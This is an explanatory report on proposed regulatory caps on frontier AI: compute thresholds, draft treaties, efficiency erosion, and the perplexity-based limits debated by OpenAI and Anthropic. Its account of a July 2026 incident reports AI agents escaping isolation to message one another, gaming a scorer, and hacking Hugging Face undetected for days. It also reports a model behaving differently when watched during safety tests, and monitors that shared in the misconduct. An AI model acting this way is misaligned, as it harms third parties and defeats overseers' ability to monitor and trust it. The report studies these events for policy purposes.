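# Regulatory caps on frontier AI capability: how they would work, how they could be enforced, and what product withdrawals show

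## What it means to cap the capability of AI

A capability cap is a rule that forbids anyone to develop or use artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a stated limit. The limit can apply to the computing power that goes into a system, to what the finished system can do, or to how quickly one generation of systems follows another. Proposals for caps cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and would not affect most other software. Neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers work, has adopted a cap. For years, most people who argued for slowing AI down were academics and sceptics of the technology. In the summer of 2026, co-founders and chief scientists of the leading companies increasingly made the same argument, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

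### How a frontier model is made and used

Developers build a frontier model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next fragment of text or code, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it, repeating this over very large amounts of material. In the second, reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and rewards good results, so that the model learns to complete tasks rather than only continue a text. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used across both stages, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

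OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips in a single Texas data centre to train its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician who co-wrote a plan for a long pause, gave Nautilus that estimate.

Training produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and running it to get answers or actions is called inference. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, which is then called a hosted model. Others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a hosted model can restrict how people use it and fix weaknesses as they are found, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* points out, but developers have very little control over a model whose weights are public.

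A rule can apply at several points along this path. A government can control the sale of chips, forbid a training run before it starts, require tests during the run, or require approval before the developer uses the model. It can also wait until the public release or later. But a rule that began at release would not cover developers' in-house use of their models before release, or of models they never release. According to Rodriguez (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) now do about three days of work for every day that its human researchers work.

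### Thresholds, caps, pauses and withdrawals

Public debate tends to confuse four different measures. A trigger threshold is a level of compute or capability above which a developer must report, test or secure a model, but may continue developing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for itself, contains thresholds of this sort. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the policy requires the company to add safeguards as its models reach specified levels of capability and risk. A cap may use the same number as a trigger threshold, but it prohibits anyone from exceeding it.

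Some proposals combine a cap with a trigger threshold. Rodriguez describes a system of checkpoints in which companies build freely until a model shows a dangerous ability, such as great skill at hacking. They must then prove that they can keep the model under control, and if they cannot, they must stop making it more powerful until they can. The rule is therefore a trigger threshold for companies with good evidence of safety and a cap for those without it.

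A pause stops an activity until a fixed date or until a condition is met. It works like a cap set at the level the field has reached when the pause begins. Legislators can also set a cap well above the level of present systems, so that it stops no one at first, and they don't have to give it an end date.

Withdrawal differs from a cap because it takes away something that people already have or can get. In product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also covers units that users already have. Most proposals for caps and pauses involve neither. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, called for a pause in 2023, it explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean a ban on systems already on the market. Three years later, Representative Greg Casar said of his own, much stricter bill that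 "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," as Scripps News reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Still, caps and withdrawals are hard to separate in practice, because if a developer exceeds a cap and the breach is discovered afterwards, the forbidden model already exists and the authorities need a way to take it out of use.

Pacing, a term that has recently become popular, means slowing the growth of capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Its advocates disagree about how much it involves. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when developers within a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level, which is close to a cap that rises on a schedule. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the word more loosely to mean that companies take enough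 time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. A company could do this without being subject to a numerical limit.

### What every cap must settle

Whoever writes a cap must decide what to measure. Training compute is attractive because a developer can state it before a run begins. Rodriguez compares a compute ceiling to a limit on a car's fuel, which works only until engineers design a more efficient engine. She cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones while reportedly using a fraction of the computing power. Measures of performance are more closely related to what people fear. They might be scores on tests of hacking or biology, or a single figure such as log-perplexity, the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text.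 Limiting the speed of progress requires measuring progress over time.

A cap also requires deciding who measures capability and when. Rodriguez complains that each company currently sets its own capability limits, tests its own models and can change the limits when it likes. An independent body would address that conflict of interest but not the weakness of the tests. By her account, GPT-6 Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. Rodriguez is arguing for a slowdown, and a company might reply that no test has ever been conclusive, but bad tests do more harm to a cap than to a reporting duty because a cap depends more on measurement. The timing also involves a trade-off, because a regulator can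 only forecast what a model will do before it is trained, but once it is trained it can be stolen.

A cap must also specify what happens when a developer reaches the limit and who can lift any halt. The developer might have to stop until it produces the required proof, apply to an agency, or delete the weights. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence* that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. More than 134,000 people have signed. The statement does not specify who would decide that consensus had been reached. That is perhaps fair in a declaration of principle, but a statute would need to specify it.

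### Five questions for past withdrawals

Caps on AI have almost no track record. The nearest evidence comes from cases where a government or company withdrew a product or halted a dangerous activity: medicines, aircraft, cars, software, certain kinds of research, and, in June 2026, two of Anthropic's models. These cases differ so much that comparing them requires a common set of questions.

1. What triggered the withdrawal? Deaths, a failed test and a forecast are very different grounds for acting, and a cap on AI would often have to rest on a forecast.
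2. What legal standard applied, and who carried the burden of proof? Some laws require the regulator to show danger, others require the maker to show safety, and in an uncertain case this can decide the outcome.
3. How long did action take after the first evidence? Much depends on whether the clock starts when the evidence exists or when somebody notices it.
4. What share of the units did the measure reach? The operator of a hosted model can cut off every user at once. With downloaded weights, nobody may know how many copies there are.
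5. How did it end? The maker may have repaired the product and put it back on sale, a substitute may have replaced it, or the order may simply have lapsed.

### How caps became a live proposal

The first call to attract worldwide attention was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March. More than 30,000 people signed it. *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023), in MIT Technology Review, lists Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio among them. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange it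 quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter did not specify a unit for measuring power. Nine days later, in its answers to questions, the institute referred to models "larger than GPT-4", though size and power are different quantities. A developer could have used this difference as a loophole, but the laboratories kept training without needing one. When the six months ended, the organisers published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

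In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei judged that the 2023 proposal had made little sense. The letter planned to spend the months it would have gained on the protocols, but he argued that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. By 2026, he thought current models gave them plenty to study.

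An accident during testing changed the debate most. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began cybersecurity trials in which tens of thousands of agents each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data, the "flag". By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to leave one another messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company whose platform developers use to share AI models.

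Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators understand, OpenAI had never built the transcript check the agents expected.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the attack began, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on 21 July. But in its technical report, OpenAI traces the first unexpected messages between agents to May, about two months before it noticed the suspicious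 activity. The company also attributes much of the activity to a research model that it used only internally, so a rule that applied at public release would not have covered that model.

Outsiders know only part of what happened. The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, studied a single week of events and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) notes that one of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the hacking. Wijk told The Indian Express that these assistants too readily accepted the reasoning of the agents under study (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

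Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. Both are judgements about where things are heading, and the incident alone cannot confirm them. It does show that a leading developer lost control of its own agents for days without knowing it. It is less clear whether a cap is the right remedy. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the tests, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. It responded with tighter isolation and monitoring. But the problem was not limited to OpenAI. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported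 four cases in which its models entered outside systems without authorisation, and Meta had disclosed an incident too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies, eventually 1,386 of them, published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case AI research became largely automatic and capability advanced faster than the ability to control it. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, supported preparing that option but warned that slower progress could delay cures and reduce the benefit from robotic labour. Two bills in Congress would regulate AI developers, apparently without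 capping capability. The AI Kill Switch Act would oblige developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because of the Hugging Face incident and the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with less and less human work. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk also endorsed the call, but said that research was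 unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, which would not limit internal use. The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were unmoved. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins" and Xi Jinping spoke of a "Cold War playbook".

On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development. The Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Six days later Trump and executives of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and does not limit capability. In early October Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday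 and more than twenty other researchers proposed a ten-year pause, enforced through chips that can run existing models but cannot practically train new ones. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but said that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

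## Limits on the computing power used in training

The most detailed caps written so far limit training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, would rather limit capability directly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that it settles for compute because governments can enforce a compute limit ahead of time. Inspectors who monitor the chips can also check how much compute a developer reports using.

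Engineers usually estimate the compute for pretraining with a rule of thumb:

compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in the model weights, and tokens are the fragments of text or code that the model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the correction, which gives the six in the formula. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those active parameters. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 80 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 10²⁶.

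That figure leaves out many other uses of computing power. In reinforcement learning, the model must generate many attempts at each task before it can learn from them, which takes additional computing power. Developers also run experiments, abandon failed runs and generate artificial training data. In distillation, a model learns from a stronger one, whose own training also required computing power. Inference, which means running the trained model, uses more and can go on for years. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), people who support thresholds disagree about whether to count only pretraining or these later uses as well. Even a single operation is an inconsistent unit, because chips work faster when they calculate with shorter, less precise numbers.

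### The figures now in law

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump later revoked the order, but the thresholds that remain in law elsewhere work in much the same way.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The provider has two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office and can argue that its model is an exception, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. If the classification stands, the provider must test the model for weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according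 to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amendments in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. But training a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is not itself an offence, and a provider can use a hundred times that much if it meets the duties that apply.

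California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Like the European threshold, California's triggers obligations but does not limit how much compute a developer may use.

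### Two proposed caps

Only drafts contain an actual prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China, published by MIRI's technical governance team in November 2025. Member states would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could pause the run if the model began to show worrying capabilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

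People could keep using existing models, but developers could not improve them much. The draft treats any further training of an older model as post-training and bans it above 10²³ FLOP. It allows continued use because anyone may already have a copy of an open-weight model, so governments cannot realistically stop people from running it. They may, however, be able to stop large modifications.

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a hundredth of the example above, and a training run at that limit would cost around a million dollars. Developers used more computing power than this to train several good models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP at about 30 as of 2025.

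MIRI argues that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, so limits should be strict, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake hard. It concedes that even a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is a gamble, because somebody might build superintelligence with less. The argument is more persuasive the surer one is of the danger. To someone who thinks the danger is remote, a worldwide ban on million-dollar training runs looks very burdensome, even with the draft's exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests.

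Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes two limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The total computation behind any model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and no AI system could run faster than 10²⁰ FLOP per second during inference. Developers would have to report models that used at least 10²⁵ FLOP in total or ran at 10¹⁸ FLOP per second or faster. Aguirre noted that no existing system had used as much as 10²⁷ FLOP, so the cap on total computation would not have blocked any developer at first.

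The speed limit is roughly the speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working as one system. A machine running at that speed would take about four months to perform 10²⁷ operations, so the two limits are similarly strict. Aguirre treats both as a backstop. He calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and relies on licensing and strict legal liability to deal with dangerous systems that stay under the cap.

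*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, compares eight proposals and finds that only four include a numerical limit. Two of the four are described above. The others are a plan by the campaigner Andrea Miotti and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a design for a "Compute Pause Button".

| Proposal | Training banned above | Running speed banned above | Permission or monitoring from |
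|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (post-training: 10²³) | no limit | 10²² FLOP, or 16 H100 chips |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit | no figure |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which is a lot even for early drafts. They differ partly because MIRI wants to keep new models below the 2025 frontier, while Aguirre mainly wants to rule out a runaway to superintelligence. The rest of the gap is probably due to there being no accepted way to estimate how dangerous a model is from the FLOP used to train it.

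### How a fixed limit erodes

Whatever number the drafters choose, it restricts less every year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. To measure how quickly, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related capability to training compute:

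capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from additional compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing Meta's Llama models within three families, since the models in each family share a training recipe but differ in how much compute Meta used to train them. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

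Suppose a legislature sets a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP and wants to hold capability where it is. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the cap has to fall to 10²⁶ ÷ 6, about 1.7 × 10²⁵, after one year and to 10²⁶ ÷ 36, about 2.8 × 10²⁴, after two. If nobody revises it, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP two years later will achieve what would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ at the start. Other plausible rates give quite different schedules:

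| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after one year | Cap after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 20 times | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP |

All four rates have some support. Threefold is an older estimate, which Scher and colleagues used, though MIRI has since written that the trend appears to be much faster. Ho and colleagues get ninefold when they follow the best algorithms of each period instead of the most capable models, and twentyfold from the Llama 3.1 family alone. They are suspicious of the twentyfold result but found no good reason to exclude it.

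The main estimate, sixfold a year, has a full range of 1 to 50. At the low end the cap would never need to change, while at the high end it would have to fall 2,500-fold in two years. The researchers also lacked the data to test whether efficiency improves equally fast for small and large runs, so they had to assume it does. Sixfold is a reasonable central guess, but it would be an unreliable number to write into a statute.

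The same measurements suggest how much a cap would slow progress if nobody ever revised it. Frontier capability was rising by about 0.55 units a year on their scale. Better algorithms would have supplied about 0.3 of that at constant compute, so freezing compute would have removed a little under half of the growth, although the uncertainty is again wide (0.1 to 0.5 units would have remained). This assumes that researchers would keep making discoveries at the same rate without being able to try them at larger scale, which is doubtful. Still, a cap at California's figure of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have affected most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, which used less than that, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer.

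MIRI's lower limits would also become less effective over time. If training became six times more efficient each year, then in about two and a half years a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permission under the draft treaty, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today, which the treaty would prohibit.

### Gains that the count misses

Critics of compute limits say that training compute is the wrong thing to measure. The AI developer Cohere, which would be subject to such limits, argues in *The Limits of Thresholds* that factors other than compute affect what a model can do, and that factors other than capability affect how risky it is. Recent progress in AI partly supports the critics. The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The growth sped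 up at roughly the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The timing doesn't prove that these methods caused the faster growth, but a cap that counted only pretraining compute would have missed the shift to them entirely.

Some proposals define training compute broadly. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and self-play as training. They count operations either in the format the developer used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever total is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching formats. Aguirre goes further in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, counting every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the preparation of its data. A distilled model's total would include all the training compute of the stronger model it learned from,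 so distillation would not be a way around the limit.

Such thorough accounting has its own problems. A company that distils a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used. Much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models, and Aguirre's method traces the computation back through such text to the point where a person significantly changed it, so somebody would have to judge which changes are significant. He also excludes trial models that people discard on their own judgement, so a laboratory could run many experiments and count only the compute for the model it keeps.

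A training limit is harder to apply to inference. The MIRI treaty would let people keep running old models, and its drafters acknowledge that governments would need more invasive controls on the use of a dangerous model once someone has trained it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models that OpenAI had already trained. Aguirre's speed limit does apply to inference, and it might restrain a very large swarm of agents if regulators treated the swarm as one system. Regulators would also have to decide whether a data centre serving millions of unrelated customers is one system or many.

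Even if regulators could measure computing power perfectly, better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less of it. One answer is to lower the limit over time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a treaty proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil under which member states would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. If they disagree, the older, looser limit returns. If the treaty instead included a schedule of reductions, the limit would fall automatically unless both governments agreed to hold it.

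But a schedule for lowering the limit has to be based on a rate of progress, and progress is uneven. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute about sevenfold on its own. That was around two years of ordinary progress, so a yearly schedule would have lowered the limit far too slowly.

Europe's experience suggests that revisions are also politically difficult. The Commission has a legal duty to update the 10²⁵ figure when necessary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany had pushed it to raise the figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that by April 2026 tens of models were about to exceed the threshold and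 the Commission still had not committed to a change. The July 2026 text of the Act still sets the threshold at 10²⁵.

Raising that figure would make sense if the aim is to pick out the few most advanced models, because the frontier keeps moving up. A cap meant to keep capability from rising has to be lowered over time. That would be harder to win support for, because each year the regulator would forbid training runs that were lawful the year before.

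A falling limit would eventually reach ordinary computers too. Aguirre admits that if the computation needed for the most capable systems fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, as it once did for image recognition, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They therefore want to ban or control research on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend them as the only way to make the compute limit last. By their estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make checking easier. The restrictions would still mean policing what scientists may study, a much larger step than licensing data centres.

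*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models, as American law already does in insurance and finance. The rules would apply to any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computing, passed a certain level, which would cover perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. The proposal is partly a response to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Critics pointed out that as computing became cheaper, the bill would cover more and more models far from the frontier, and legislators later added a condition that training had cost at least $100 million.

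The proposal deals well with several gaps in counting training compute. A rule for the whole company can cover powerful products that may combine several models with other software, and whose abilities may depend on how much computing the company uses to run them. It can also cover risks that a FLOP total doesn't measure, such as how staff guard secret algorithms or whether anyone inside could sabotage the safety systems. It could also apply to models used only in-house.

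Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose a cap and take no position on how strict the rules should be. A legislature could combine the two ideas, for instance by limiting the total computing power a large developer may use for research in a year. That cap would face the erosion problem in another form. A spending test keeps up with the frontier as long as the leading companies remain the biggest spenders, but if the cost of a given capability keeps falling, a company too small to be covered could in a few years build a model as capable as this year's most advanced.

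## Limits on how well a model performs

A limit on performance applies to the finished model regardless of how much computing power went into it, so a developer could not avoid the limit by using a more efficient algorithm. But such a limit requires a numerical measure of performance. In late 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly disagreed about one candidate, log-perplexity, which measures a model's prediction error.

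### How log-perplexity works

Testers take a text that the model did not see in training and go through it token by token. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the testers record the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

p₁ is the probability the model gave the correct first token, p₂ the correct second token, and so on. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39, −0.22 and −0.92, so the log-perplexity is 3.22 ÷ 4, or about 0.80. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. In the example it is about 2.2, which means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.2 equally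 likely tokens.

Engineers also call this measure pretraining loss, or just loss. They calculate it for the base model, the model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning.

### OpenAI's proposal

Laboratories rarely disclose these figures, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did so on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using a test text from the company's codebase. GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, scored about 0.99. GPT-4, which could usefully reason through a problem in writing, scored about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the third model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be.

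His case for the measure is that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later methods mostly draw them out. Benchmarks go out of date. The tests that suited GPT-2 were largely useless by GPT-4, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. He also fears that AI systems will soon make discoveries about pretraining itself, perhaps as early as 2027, and that methods for monitoring models will not improve fast enough to keep up.

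He therefore wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI, and could then move on to the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

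Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. He also did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as Reuters noted in a report cited by IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*. According to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026), Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called eight days later for limits that would rise as safety improved, but they also gave no number or deadline and did not say who would judge compliance.

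The companies would not have long to settle these details. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI's best internal model had a log-perplexity of 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

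Some research supports using a threshold. Du and colleagues (2024) found that on certain tasks, models do no better than random guessing until their loss falls below a particular value, after which they improve. Models of different sizes with the same loss also performed equally well. But all the models compared had the same training data, tokenization and architecture, whereas competing companies' models differ in these respects.

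A dangerous threshold is also hard to locate in advance. Pachocki says nobody could have predicted that these abilities would appear at these values, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point more sharply in response. Some of any text is unpredictable, so a model's loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows the lowest value it could reach. Pachocki expects that near this minimum, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in ability. If so, evenly spaced limits on loss would allow bigger and bigger jumps in ability.

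### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the losses of Anthropic's own models. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of his article. The two companies measure loss on different texts and in different units, so losses can be compared only within each company.

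| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

If the companies had agreed on a limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A regulator who saw only the losses of the three Claude models could not have told them apart, yet the last scored about 10 points more than the first.

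*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable. But a regulator enforcing a cap wants to be sure that the models it permits are not too powerful, and a high loss is poor evidence of that.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity does not capture the gains from written reasoning, which is one reason he mentioned "other measurements". A limit on the base model would still restrict the starting point for reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's history suggests that models could improve a lot under such a limit. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would probably have allowed most of what OpenAI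 released in between, including its first reasoning models.

The relation between loss and capability also seems to have changed in 2026. OpenAI's losses began to fall much faster, but scores on capability indices did not speed up as much. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the loss curve comes from how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes another hypothesis, from METR's researchers, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas a model can often write thousands of tokens before it answers a benchmark question. METR published this hypothesis in a research note that it had reviewed less thoroughly than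 its usual reports.

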